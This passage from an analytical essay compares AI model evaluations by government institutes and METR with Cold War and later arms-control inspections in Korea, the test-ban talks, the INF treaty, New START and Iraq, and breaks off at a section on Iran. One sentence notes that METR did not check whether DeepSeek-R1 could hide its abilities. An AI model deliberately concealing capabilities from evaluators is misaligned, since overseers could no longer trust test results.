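A British partner gives Moonshot some reason to take the results more seriously. According to Just Security, UK AISI's publications had covered only American systems until 2026, so it had already examined Moonshot's competitors. Britain also has less to gain from excluding Chinese models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a ban would most hurt British firms that cannot afford the largest American developers' fees, and that UK AISI is valuable because of its technical credibility.

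But Britain is a close American ally, and some supporters of joint testing want it for reasons Moonshot would dislike. The Just Security article argues that joint assessments would make restrictions "much harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism". It suggests inviting more governments, including Taiwan's, and using the results to help decide which Chinese models American firms may host. It also calls for the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers. If Washington followed this advice, a more credible test would do Moonshot more harm. Moonshot would have a better reason to accept the findings if a good result could protect its access to the American market. The article proposes treating any model that meets the standards as safe, but predicts that no current Chinese model would come close.

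Open methods also help, because a developer can check the work without trusting whoever did it. Moonshot can run the public Chrome benchmark itself and compare its score with the institutes' 32%. DeepSeek cannot do the same with PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in other languages. V4 scored 44% on that test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI keeps the tasks secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. It could publish tasks once it stops using them, or let a laboratory that both sides accept run the private ones.

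Unlike the government's evaluators, METR has no national mission, and its report on DeepSeek-R1 did not discuss which country was ahead. The report was one of three that METR published in 2025 on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, without either company's involvement. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes tests on a copy of R1 hosted by a third party. R1 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took human experts about 35 minutes, which put it level with the best models of seven months earlier. METR warned that it had made only a moderate effort to bring out R1's full abilities and had not checked whether the model could hide them.

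METR found a seven-month gap, close to the eight months CAISI found, although the two tested different models more than a year apart. The similarity is weak evidence that CAISI's political mission did not distort its estimate. METR may still not look neutral to DeepSeek, since it is American and relies on DeepSeek's competitors for access to their models. It also keeps most of its tasks private. DeepSeek has no recorded reply to either evaluator, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would prefer METR.

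These tests have not reassured many people in the United States either. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans still worry that China has a secret advantage the benchmarks miss. More tests of published models cannot settle that worry, because inspectors can't find out what a Chinese company is training or using in private unless the company or its government gives them access.

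## Neutral and rival inspectors in the Cold War

Rival governments that agree to inspection must also decide where the inspectors will come from. The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 gave the job to four countries it called neutral, but their inspectors had to stop after less than three years. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other, and each side's inspectors lived beside the other's factories for thirteen years.

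### The neutral commission in Korea

The Korean armistice barred both sides from reinforcing their armies, though each could rotate up to 35,000 soldiers a month and replace worn-out weapons one for one. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, which had to check compliance. The US-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. A country counted as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were allies of the Soviet Union.

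The commission had twenty inspection teams, and each side's nominees supplied half the officers on every team. Five teams in the North and five in the South watched the ports, airfields and railway stations through which troops and weapons could legally enter. The other ten could travel to investigate reported violations elsewhere. When the four members split two against two, nobody could break the tie. A separate commission on prisoners of war had the same four members but also an Indian chairman, as Hays and Polišenská (2018) record in *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace*.

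Inspectors in North Korea saw very little. They had to announce each check two hours ahead and could not examine original shipping documents. At the Manpo border station they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North's declarations exactly.

In October 1953 the UN Command asked for a team to visit the airfield at Uiju, where it believed the North had smuggled in crated jet fighters. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit, and when the team arrived it found no crates. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's log, to learn whether the planes there had arrived before or after the armistice. The base commander refused, and the commission never agreed on a report.

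The reason for the delay later emerged from Czech archives. Tomáš Smetánka, a former Czech ambassador to South Korea, writes in the volume edited by Hays and Polišenská that Polish and Czechoslovak delegates held about a hundred secret meetings with Chinese and North Korean officers in the commission's first year. Records of about fifty survive. A Chinese officer typically told the delegates what line to take the next day. Before the Uiju visit, a Chinese officer explained that the hosts needed time to prepare. Afterwards, a Czechoslovak delegate complained that the hosts had wasted that time, since 46 hours was enough to clear the airfield of everything except bombed-out planes.

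The participants classified these records as secret and had no reason to invent their own misconduct, so the American charge of partiality was right about two of the four neutrals. Some have argued that the Swedes and Swiss served the Americans in much the same way. American files provide some evidence on this question, which the Czech files cannot settle. The U.S. State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1954) describes a confidential attempt to persuade both governments to withdraw their inspectors. According to Jonsson, both governments thought the commission was useless but still refused to leave on American terms.

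South Korea's main complaint was that the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors were spies. Its government claimed that disguised Soviet officers controlled them, according to The Press' *Appeal by Rhee* (1955). According to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department (1954), someone fired four shots into the inspectors' mess hall at Pusan in the summer of 1954, and attackers threw homemade bombs into their compound at Kunsan. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw some justification for the suspicion but thought the inspectors had probably learned nothing the Communists would not have found out anyway, according to Papers Past's *Warning by Dulles*.

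The North also feared leaks. In the secret meetings, Chinese officers said that North Korea was importing factories connected with its defence and could not let the enemy learn what they were. Nominating half the inspectors did not protect that secret, because every team also included Swedes or Swiss.

Inspectors in the South at first received much fuller reports than in the North. From April 1954 the UN Command copied the North's restrictions, stopped showing original documents and made inspectors apply before they could check troop rotations. With both sides now limiting access, the commission knew only what the two commands chose to tell it.

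North Korea and China still wanted to keep the commission, though not because they trusted it. At a conference in Beijing in August 1954, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates to keep it busy and be friendlier to the Swedes and Swiss. He wanted the world to blame the Americans if the commission collapsed.

On May 31, 1956, the UN Command announced it was suspending inspections in the South. It accused the North of breaking the armistice and the commission's Polish and Czechoslovak members of obstruction. By its count, the North had filed 162 reports on weapons shipments, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the UN Command had filed 1,969. By June 12 the commission had withdrawn all its teams to the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. A year later the UN Command suspended the limit on new weapons.

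The Americans had a military motive as well as a grievance. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* (1955) shows that the American commander already wanted to dissolve the commission and end the limits on reinforcements. American diplomats thought this legally and politically unwise. The Korean historian Kim Bo-Young argues that the 1956 suspension prepared the way for missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. Distrust of the inspectors probably strengthened the military motive, because a limit that nobody could check in the North seemed to bind only the South. Worsening relations don't explain the suspension well, since the two blocs were on somewhat better terms in 1956 than in 1953.

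The commission survived as a largely symbolic body. Jonsson finds that both North and South wanted it to stay after 1956, when it could no longer inspect anything.

### Khrushchev and the neutral administrator

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in October 1958, and all three soon stopped testing during the talks. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union had agreed that a single impartial administrator would run the inspection system.

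On March 21, 1961, the Soviet Union changed its position and called for a council of three, with one member each from the Soviet bloc, the West and the uncommitted countries, which could act only if all three agreed. In a memorandum reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State*, Kennedy's disarmament adviser John McCloy argued that this would destroy the idea of independent inspection. The council would have allowed the same deadlock as in Korea, since the uncommitted member could not outvote either side.

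The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men, according to The Press' *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961). U.S. State Department records show that he repeated the point to President Kennedy in Vienna that June and said the Congo had convinced him of it. The UN had sent peacekeepers there under its Swedish secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, and the Soviet Union thought Hammarskjöld had sided with the West.

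The Korean case partly supports Khrushchev's view, because two supposedly neutral delegations took instructions from one side. But those delegations came from his own allies. The Swedes and Swiss resisted American pressure, so officials from neutral countries did not always serve the bloc that had nominated them.

Khrushchev also objected that inspection was a cover for spying, and even a perfectly neutral administrator would not have met that objection. In May 1961 he told the American ambassador that the proposed control posts would be "merely spying organizations", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 2888 from Moscow, May 24*. He told Lippmann that the Western demand for about twenty inspections a year was a demand to reconnoitre the whole country. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans believed, and secrecy concealed the shortage. Coe and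 Vaynman's theory predicts that a state with such a weakness to hide will refuse inspection, whoever the inspectors are.

Khrushchev also promised to accept any controls the West wanted once both sides had agreed to disarm completely. This is consistent with a real fear of espionage, since a disarmed country has fewer military secrets. The promise also risked little, because talks on general disarmament had achieved nothing in fifteen years. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kennedy concluded that Moscow had lost interest in a test ban, perhaps because of Chinese pressure. Khrushchev had told the ambassador that his scientists had plans for a weapon that would need half as much fissionable material, but they could not be sure of it without a test. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961. Some of the argument about neutral inspectors may therefore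 have been a way to delay an agreement that Moscow no longer wanted.

### The non-aligned proposal and the last seven inspections

In April 1962 eight non-aligned states, including India, Sweden, Brazil and Egypt, proposed a compromise. Countries would keep their own seismic stations and send the data to an international commission of scientists, who might come from non-aligned countries. If the scientists could not identify a tremor, the country where it occurred would have to give them more information and could invite them to visit.

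The proposal did not make clear whether a country had to issue that invitation. The Soviet Union treated it as voluntary and accepted the plan as a basis for discussion, while demanding a halt to tests during the talks. The Spectator (1962) called this a ploy to delay an American test series or make the United States look responsible for a breakdown. Whatever the motive, Khrushchev had accepted a role for neutral scientists who could not enter Soviet territory without permission. He seems to have cared more about their right of entry than their neutrality. The Americans worried that a country that had just carried out a secret test would be the least likely to invite anyone in.

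In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three compulsory inspections a year, apparently believing that Washington would accept that. The Americans had lowered their demand from about twenty, but only to seven. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* called the difference too small to matter to either country and urged the negotiators to move on to other questions, such as who would serve on the inspection teams.

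The difference between three and seven inspections could matter more than it seems. In an invented example, seismographs detect 70 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of which are secret tests. Inspectors choose sites at random but always recognise a test when they visit one. Three visits give them about a 20% chance of finding at least one test, while seven give them about 42%. Seven visits also expose more than twice as many places to foreign inspectors. The United States would have had better chances than these because it would have picked the most suspicious tremors.

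The two sides never closed the gap. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, but did not ban underground tests. It came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when both governments wanted to reduce tension. Better relations helped produce the treaty, but the Soviet Union still did not admit inspectors.

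### When Moscow accepted American surveillance

At a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft could fly over each other's territory. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that the Soviet Union definitively rejected this offer of equal access two weeks later.

The summit was a relatively friendly moment in the Cold War, so hostility alone cannot explain the refusal. Open Skies would have given both sides the same rights, but the United States would have gained more from them. The Soviet Union could already learn a great deal about American bases from newspapers and public maps, while American planners knew little about where Soviet bases were.

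By 1963 the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites, and it quietly stopped objecting to American ones. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* suggests that Soviet leaders had realised satellites were as useful to them as to the United States. It also cites the thaw after the missile crisis, American silence about what the satellites could see, and the difficulty of interfering with them. These explanations are hard to separate. But the satellites collected much the same information as Open Skies flights would have, so the Soviet Union was willing to tolerate exposure once it also gained from the arrangement.

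### Inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the treaty let each side keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants. On July 2, 1988, the main American team reached Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled missiles, and the first Soviet team reached a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, part of an official history, describes their work.

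| | Americans at Votkinsk | Soviets at Magna |
|---|---|---|
| **Looking for** | Banned SS-20 missiles | Rocket stages as large as the first stage of the banned Pershing II |
| **Fence patrols** | 4.7 kilometres | About 3.2 kilometres |
| **Traffic** | All vehicles and railcars leaving the plant | All vehicles leaving the plant |
| **Equipment in the first year** | Infrared profilers, cameras and traffic gates | Measuring tape and a fixed rod |

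Both teams worked around the clock, but they watched the exits and fences and could not tour the workshops. A private company, Hercules, owned the Utah plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American general in charge told the local press before the Soviet inspectors came that escorts would make sure the inspectors did what they had to, "but no more". At Votkinsk, Soviet escorts and interpreters attended every measurement. Both sides kept an original copy of each inspection report, so neither could change the report later.

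Each government could retaliate if the other mistreated its inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and that the American commanders often flew to Utah to see it for themselves. Within the American government, adherence to the treaty and reciprocal treatment became the two principles for answering Soviet requests.

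Reciprocity gave each side something in return for what it exposed, though it did not stop the spying that Vaynman describes. The two sides still quarrelled about how much the inspectors could see. The plant at Votkinsk also made a permitted long-range missile that resembled the banned one, and the Americans planned to tell them apart with CargoScan, a machine that imaged the inside of railcars. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that technical problems and negotiations delayed the machine, and that Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty used the delay to argue that nobody could verify peace. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides disputed the machine's use and in March 1990 agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns but still let it do its job. They also had a joint commission in Geneva for such disputes.

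Better political relations are the best explanation for why inspections began when they did. Moscow could have had reciprocal inspections decades earlier but refused them. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and was making the Soviet Union more open, which reduced the value of secrecy. But once the inspections began, they continued through the collapse of the Soviet Union and the bitter dispute over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, and ended on schedule in 2001.

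Experience with inspecting one kind of missile also made it easier to inspect others. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones, where more was at stake. They even agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The later collapse of the 1987 treaty is weak evidence about the inspectors, because the United States withdrew in 2019, eighteen years after the last inspections, over a Russian missile that it considered a violation.

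### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil have made mutual inspection permanent. In the 1970s and 1980s both had nuclear plants that international inspectors could not visit, and each worried that the other might build a bomb. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Each country's inspectors check nuclear material in the other country. The inspectors come from the two countries' nuclear institutions and work for the agency when it needs them.

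The arrangement between Brazil and Argentina relies on inspectors' loyalty to their own country, not on their neutrality. A Brazilian engineer has good reason to look for a secret Argentine weapons programme. Each government also knows that the other will inspect its plants in turn.

The political explanation is especially strong here, because Argentina and Brazil had built trust before the inspectors arrived. Civilian governments replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The presidents then visited each other's most sensitive enrichment plants, years before the agency existed. Inspections confirmed a reconciliation that was already well advanced. Inspections have since continued even while presidents of the two countries insulted each other in public, though those quarrels never threatened war.

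Two friendly neighbours could agree to overlook each other's violations, so mutual inspection alone could not reassure other countries. Argentina and Brazil therefore also signed a four-party agreement with their joint agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit the same plants. In 2004 Brazil refused to give the international inspectors a full view of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying the machines contained commercial secrets, and the two sides had to negotiate a compromise.

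### New START

In 2012 an American defence agency attributed cooperation between Russia and the United States "through various international climates" to growing trust, according to The Moscow Times (2012). New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, was a hard test of that claim. Each side declared its weapons and their locations, and could make up to 18 inspections a year to check the other's declarations.

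At first the inspections continued even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and the United States imposed sanctions. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when they stopped because of the pandemic.

In August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States wanted to resume inspections under the New START treaty. Russia refused, arguing that Western sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace would keep its inspectors from reaching American bases on equal terms. The United States denied that anything was stopping Russian inspectors. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He objected to letting Americans into Russian nuclear bases while, he said, the West was helping Ukraine attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck one of Russia's main bomber bases two months earlier.

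Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's weapons limits. But the United States responded by withholding its own data and denying inspections, much as the UN Command had copied North Korea's restrictions in 1954. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

Russia's complaint about travel was at least partly a pretext, since Russia later gave the war as its reason. But it also shows a weakness of mutual inspection, because either side can stop inspections by claiming that the other has made access unequal. Putin, by contrast, was worried about what inspectors might help an enemy do, and Russia had never supposed that American inspectors were neutral.

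The inequality used earlier for leaks, b > q × f × L, shows how a war can end an arrangement that had survived years of bad relations. Rival inspectors will certainly report what they see, so q is 1. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to the inspected party, the chance to inspect its rival is worth another 6, and the party would lose 100 if the rival learned all its secrets. It can accept inspections that expose up to 16% of those secrets. If a war doubles the potential loss to 200, the limit falls to 8%, and the party can no longer accept a visit that exposes 12%.

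Reciprocity can therefore replace neutrality as long as both sides want what they get in return. Political relations affect how much each side has to lose, but ordinary hostility did not end inspections in 1999 or 2014. Inspections ended because of a war in which one party was arming the other's enemy, although the pandemic had already interrupted them and made it easier for Russia to refuse them.

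A neutral inspectorate would have removed the argument about Russian visas, because Russia would not have needed to send its own people to American bases. It would have done less to ease the fear of attack, unless Russia trusted the inspectors to keep its secrets. New START had no second set of inspectors, but Argentina and Brazil have some protection against a similar breakdown because international inspectors could continue their visits if the two countries stopped inspecting each other.

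## United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq

Iraq accepted United Nations weapons inspectors in 1991 because it had just lost the Gulf War. It accused them of spying for the United States. American officials denied this until January 1999, when they admitted that Washington had kept some of what the inspectors' listening operation picked up. By then the inspectors had left Iraq, and the UN soon replaced their organisation.

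### Consent under coercion

On April 3, 1991, weeks after a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of a permanent ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq complied, and assigned the nuclear work to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with help from UNSCOM. The Los Angeles Times (1991) counted these among the strictest surrender terms in military history. On April 6, Iraq's foreign minister accepted the terms but called them unjust.

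Iraq faced heavy penalties for refusing inspections. It could not freely export oil until it had disarmed, and a breach of the ceasefire terms could restart the war. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, put the lost oil income at $30 million a day. He recalls in *Rolf Ekeus* (Yale-UN Oral History, 2000) that he therefore expected Iraq to disarm quickly, though he also says that UNSCOM was "foisted upon Iraq".

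Iraq could reject inspectors who came under ordinary nuclear safeguards, but it had no right to reject UNSCOM's. The clearest sign of neutrality it got was that UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, was from Sweden, which had not fought in the Gulf War. Once Ekeus concluded that Iraq was lying, he treated it as guilty until proven innocent.

### Lent staff and foreign intelligence

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying their salaries. Ekeus made each inspector sign a contract to report only to him and take no orders from their home government. In an interview with Arms Control Today, *Shifting Priorities* (2000), he defended borrowing staff as a way to get good people cheaply without creating a permanent bureaucracy.

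UNSCOM also needed skills that few people outside intelligence agencies have. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, whose American pilot was formally under UNSCOM's command. But the UN had nobody who could interpret the photographs, as the American inspector Scott Ritter says in FRONTLINE's television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999). Ritter, a former Marine intelligence officer, thought the CIA's analysis was poor, so he took the pictures to Israel. The Israelis could add what they knew about the buildings, and in return they got to see American imagery. CIA paramilitary specialists helped to plan inspections, with Ekeus's knowledge. According to TIME, at least 40 countries contributed to UNSCOM's work, and Russia sent a senior KGB officer.

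David Kay, who led early nuclear inspections, told FRONTLINE that he would have found nothing without satellite photographs and other intelligence. But he called the arrangement "a bargain with the devil", because intelligence agencies would eventually use their access for their own purposes.

On one of the first inspections, in 1991, American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington. Ekeus told Barton Gellman of the Washington Post that he stopped this. Ekeus also feared leaks to Iraq, so he told only the mission planner and the operations officer where a team would go next. The inspectors found out after they arrived in Iraq.

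### What the inspectors found

In the summer of 1991, Kay's team chased a convoy of trucks that had slipped out of the back gate of a military base. Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads, but the team photographed the cargo, which turned out to be calutrons, giant magnets for enriching uranium. In September the team found papers in Baghdad that described Iraq's plans for a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days and let them leave with their evidence after the United States threatened to intervene.

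Iraq's biological weapons programme took longer to uncover. Iraq denied the programme existed until July 1995, when it admitted to it but not to putting biological agents into weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein, defected to Jordan and revealed that Iraq had done so. In 1996 inspectors buried 17 tons of material for growing bacteria, then blew up Al-Hakam, the plant where Iraq had produced anthrax. Tests at the time had found nothing in samples they took there in 1991, but newer DNA tests found traces of anthrax.

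UNSCOM also tried to account for all 819 Scud missiles Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. Inspectors subtracted the missiles fired in wars and asked Iraq for proof of each one it said it had tested or destroyed. The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq* credits UNSCOM and the IAEA with ridding Iraq of most of its prohibited weapons capability.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on records captured after the 2003 invasion, describes how Saddam ordered the secret destruction of undeclared weapons in 1991, hoping that UNSCOM's inspectors would find nothing and leave. But Iraq also destroyed the records that could have proved what it had done. So in the late 1990s UNSCOM, which Iraq had lied to for years, was still looking for weapons that mostly no longer existed.

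### The scanners

By 1995 inspectors often reached a suspected site and found it empty. Hussein Kamel explained that the units hiding the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. Ritter persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply commercial radio scanners, and in 1996 Ekeus approved missions in which inspectors carried them around Iraq to record those units' conversations.

According to a Washington Post article of January 8, 1999, which Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The results came too late to catch anyone moving weapons, but they showed how Iraq hid things. Ekeus said he had told Security Council members in early 1997 that the search might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

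In March 1998 the United States took over and replaced the scanners with automatic devices that sent the intercepts to its National Security Agency (NSA). Only two people at UNSCOM could see the results: Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, and Butler's American deputy, Charles Duelfer. The United States passed on what it considered relevant to banned weapons and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government. UNSCOM could not tell what it was missing. Its officials became so suspicious that the Americans let them visit NSA headquarters to look at the raw material.

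American officials confirmed this operation but insisted that they had shared everything relevant. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reports that Ritter, who resigned in August 1998, told the Boston Globe that UNSCOM had not received a single briefing since the takeover. The officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, whom the FBI was investigating over his contacts with Israel. Ritter also says in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999) that Britain had withdrawn its staff because the Americans would not explain how they would use the data. An Australian specialist who ran the equipment had complained to Ritter that it was collecting far more than UNSCOM's work required. Ritter had a grievance by then, but even by the American officials' account, UNSCOM did not control the information.

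### The hidden antennas

A second operation was worse for UNSCOM, because its chairmen apparently knew nothing about it. UNSCOM had cameras at many of the more than 300 sites it monitored, and inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas inside to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave communications. The intercepts helped American military planners, but one inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in an army corps's troop rotations.

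Gellman's sources said that American officials had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control and judged discovery unlikely. The officials did not tell Ekeus or Butler, but the CIA told Duelfer so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American air force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge over how little the engineer disclosed, and Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

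The evidence for the antennas is weaker than for the scanners, since it comes from documents and anonymous officials that only Gellman had access to. The White House would not say whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* Ekeus at first thought the story could not be true, because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. If Gellman was right, being free to examine the equipment did not protect Iraq from spying.

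Ekeus later changed his emphasis. In 2002, according to BBC News, he publicly accused the United States and other countries of manipulating UNSCOM, and said the Americans had wanted to know how Iraq's security services worked and where Saddam was.

It is still unclear whether the United States used UNSCOM's information to choose bombing targets. In December 1998 American and British aircraft attacked Iraq for four days. Ritter noticed that bombs had hit the sleeping quarters of Saddam's bodyguards at a barracks in Tikrit, and argued that only his inspection team could have supplied that detail. Butler doubted it, because the Pentagon had so many other sources. American officials told TIME that the 1998 devices had recorded details that could help with targeting, but had added little to what the officials already knew.

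### Whether spying ended Iraq's cooperation

Many of Iraq's accusations of spying were false or premature when it first made them. Iraq shot at, detained and blocked inspectors in 1991 and 1992, about four years before either eavesdropping operation began, while it was hiding weapons programmes. American team leaders sent reports to Washington in 1991, which gave the accusations some basis, but this does not explain why Iraq was burning documents when the first chemical weapons team arrived. By November 1997, when Iraq expelled the American inspectors as spies, the accusation was largely true of the American operation, though not of every inspector.

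Ekeus told Arms Control Today that routine monitoring, which relied partly on the cameras, caused few complaints. The confrontations came when inspectors searched places that Iraq had not declared. This is strong evidence against espionage alone having destroyed cooperation, because if spying had been Iraq's main objection, Iraq should have objected most to the parts of UNSCOM's work that the spies used. However, Iraq may not have known about the antennas.

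After 1995 the inspectors asked to search sites closer to Saddam, including palaces and the offices of the security services. Saddam had survived a CIA-backed coup attempt in 1996, and even inspectors who told Washington nothing would have learned how he protected himself. So Iraq had reason to obstruct an effective inspector whether or not it still had weapons to hide, much as Coe and Vaynman's theory of exposure predicts.

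Iraq also stopped believing that cooperation would end the sanctions. Saddam recorded many of his private meetings, and in one from August 1991 he complained that he had given up all his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange. Every new admission made Iraq look more deceitful. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a trap in which the sanctions stayed in place whether Iraq revealed more or kept denying. In March 1997, the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In August 1998, Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating.

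*Sanctions with Inspectors* considers this loss of hope the main reason for Iraq's defiance. The recordings make that explanation more convincing than one based on Iraq's public complaints, since Saddam had less reason to pretend in front of his own advisers. They don't rule out a real fear of spies as well. Iraqi officials saw the palace searches as proof that Washington was using the weapons issue to remove Saddam.

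The inspectors had left just before the December bombing, so the newspaper reports that followed did not cause the breakdown, but they made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. China, France and Russia already wanted a less confrontational body, and Ekeus thought the affair had given UNSCOM's critics a way to attack it. Butler, who denied having handed any operation to the Americans, feared that such spying would also discredit inspectors elsewhere. Iran has since made similar accusations against the IAEA.

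### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, nominated Ekeus to run it, but the council would not agree and chose Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. Blix's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) addressed several of UNSCOM's weaknesses.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
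|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Mostly on loan from governments, which paid them | Mostly UN employees, whom UN rules bar from taking instructions from any government |
| **Unpaid experts from governments** | Common | Only in special circumstances, with the chairman's approval |
| **Intelligence** | Some exchange with the governments that helped | One-way, from governments to UNMOVIC, through the chairman or a single office |
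| **Equipment** | American technicians installed and maintained the camera relays | UNMOVIC's own technical division responsible for installing and maintaining equipment |

Blix also planned to recruit from as many countries as possible and to teach inspectors about Iraqi sensitivities. Former UNSCOM staff could apply for jobs but had no right to them.

The rule on equipment addressed the hidden antennas most directly. With staff on the UN payroll, a government could also no longer simply recall an official who asked awkward questions, as Washington had recalled the colonel. But UNSCOM's inspectors had also signed contracts that barred them from reporting to their governments, and someone on a UN salary can still break such a promise. Ekeus disputed that UNMOVIC was more of a UN operation than UNSCOM had been.

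The one-way rule also gave intelligence agencies less reason to share their best information, because they got nothing back. UNSCOM had depended on such information to find hidden sites, so Blix's plan allowed UNMOVIC to discuss intelligence with the governments that supplied it and to tell them what would be useful.

### Reform or the threat of war

Despite the reforms, Iraq rejected UNMOVIC and kept inspectors out for more than two years, partly because the council now offered only to suspend sanctions, not to lift them. Iraq also still used the spying affair to its advantage. On September 2, 2002, its UN ambassador sent the secretary-general a letter that cited Ekeus's radio interview as evidence of American espionage. *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (Aldouri, 2002) reproduces the letter.

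Later that month Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors, and they returned in November. UNMOVIC's rules on staff and intelligence had been in place since 2000, but the United States was now threatening to invade, so the threat explains Iraq's decision much better than the reforms do. Ekeus agreed, saying in November that without pressure on Iraq the world could "forget it" (Reuters, 2002).

This does not prove that the reforms were useless. In a hypothetical example, a state expects sanctions to continue whatever it does, and an attack would do it 40 units of harm. It expects leaks to do 15 units of harm if governments lend the inspectors and 10 if the UN employs them. If refusing inspectors makes an attack 10 percentage points more likely, admitting them avoids 4 units of expected harm, so the state refuses both kinds. If refusing makes an attack 50 points more likely, admitting them avoids 20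 units, so it accepts both. The reforms affect its decision only if refusal adds between 25 and 37.5 points to the risk of attack. The added risk for Iraq may have risen from below that range to above it, in which case its behaviour does not show whether it trusted UNMOVIC more.

A threat works this way only if the state believes admitting inspectors might prevent the attack. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Iraq had little confidence in this in 2002 and even less in 2003. Blix told the Security Council in March 2003 that Iraq's latest letters contained only limited new information. Iraq had no active weapons programme left to admit to, and it had destroyed much of the evidence that could have proved the programmes were over. The United States and its allies invaded that month and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

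## Nuclear inspectors in Iran

Iran also accuses its inspectors of helping its enemies, although nobody has shown that the International Atomic Energy Agency hosted anything like the American listening operations in Iraq. The agency, which some proposals for AI inspection would copy, has had no access to Iran's most important nuclear sites since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed them. Iran's most serious complaint, which does not depend on spying, is that other governments used the inspectors' findings as a reason to attack.

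### The 1974 agreement and the 2015 deal

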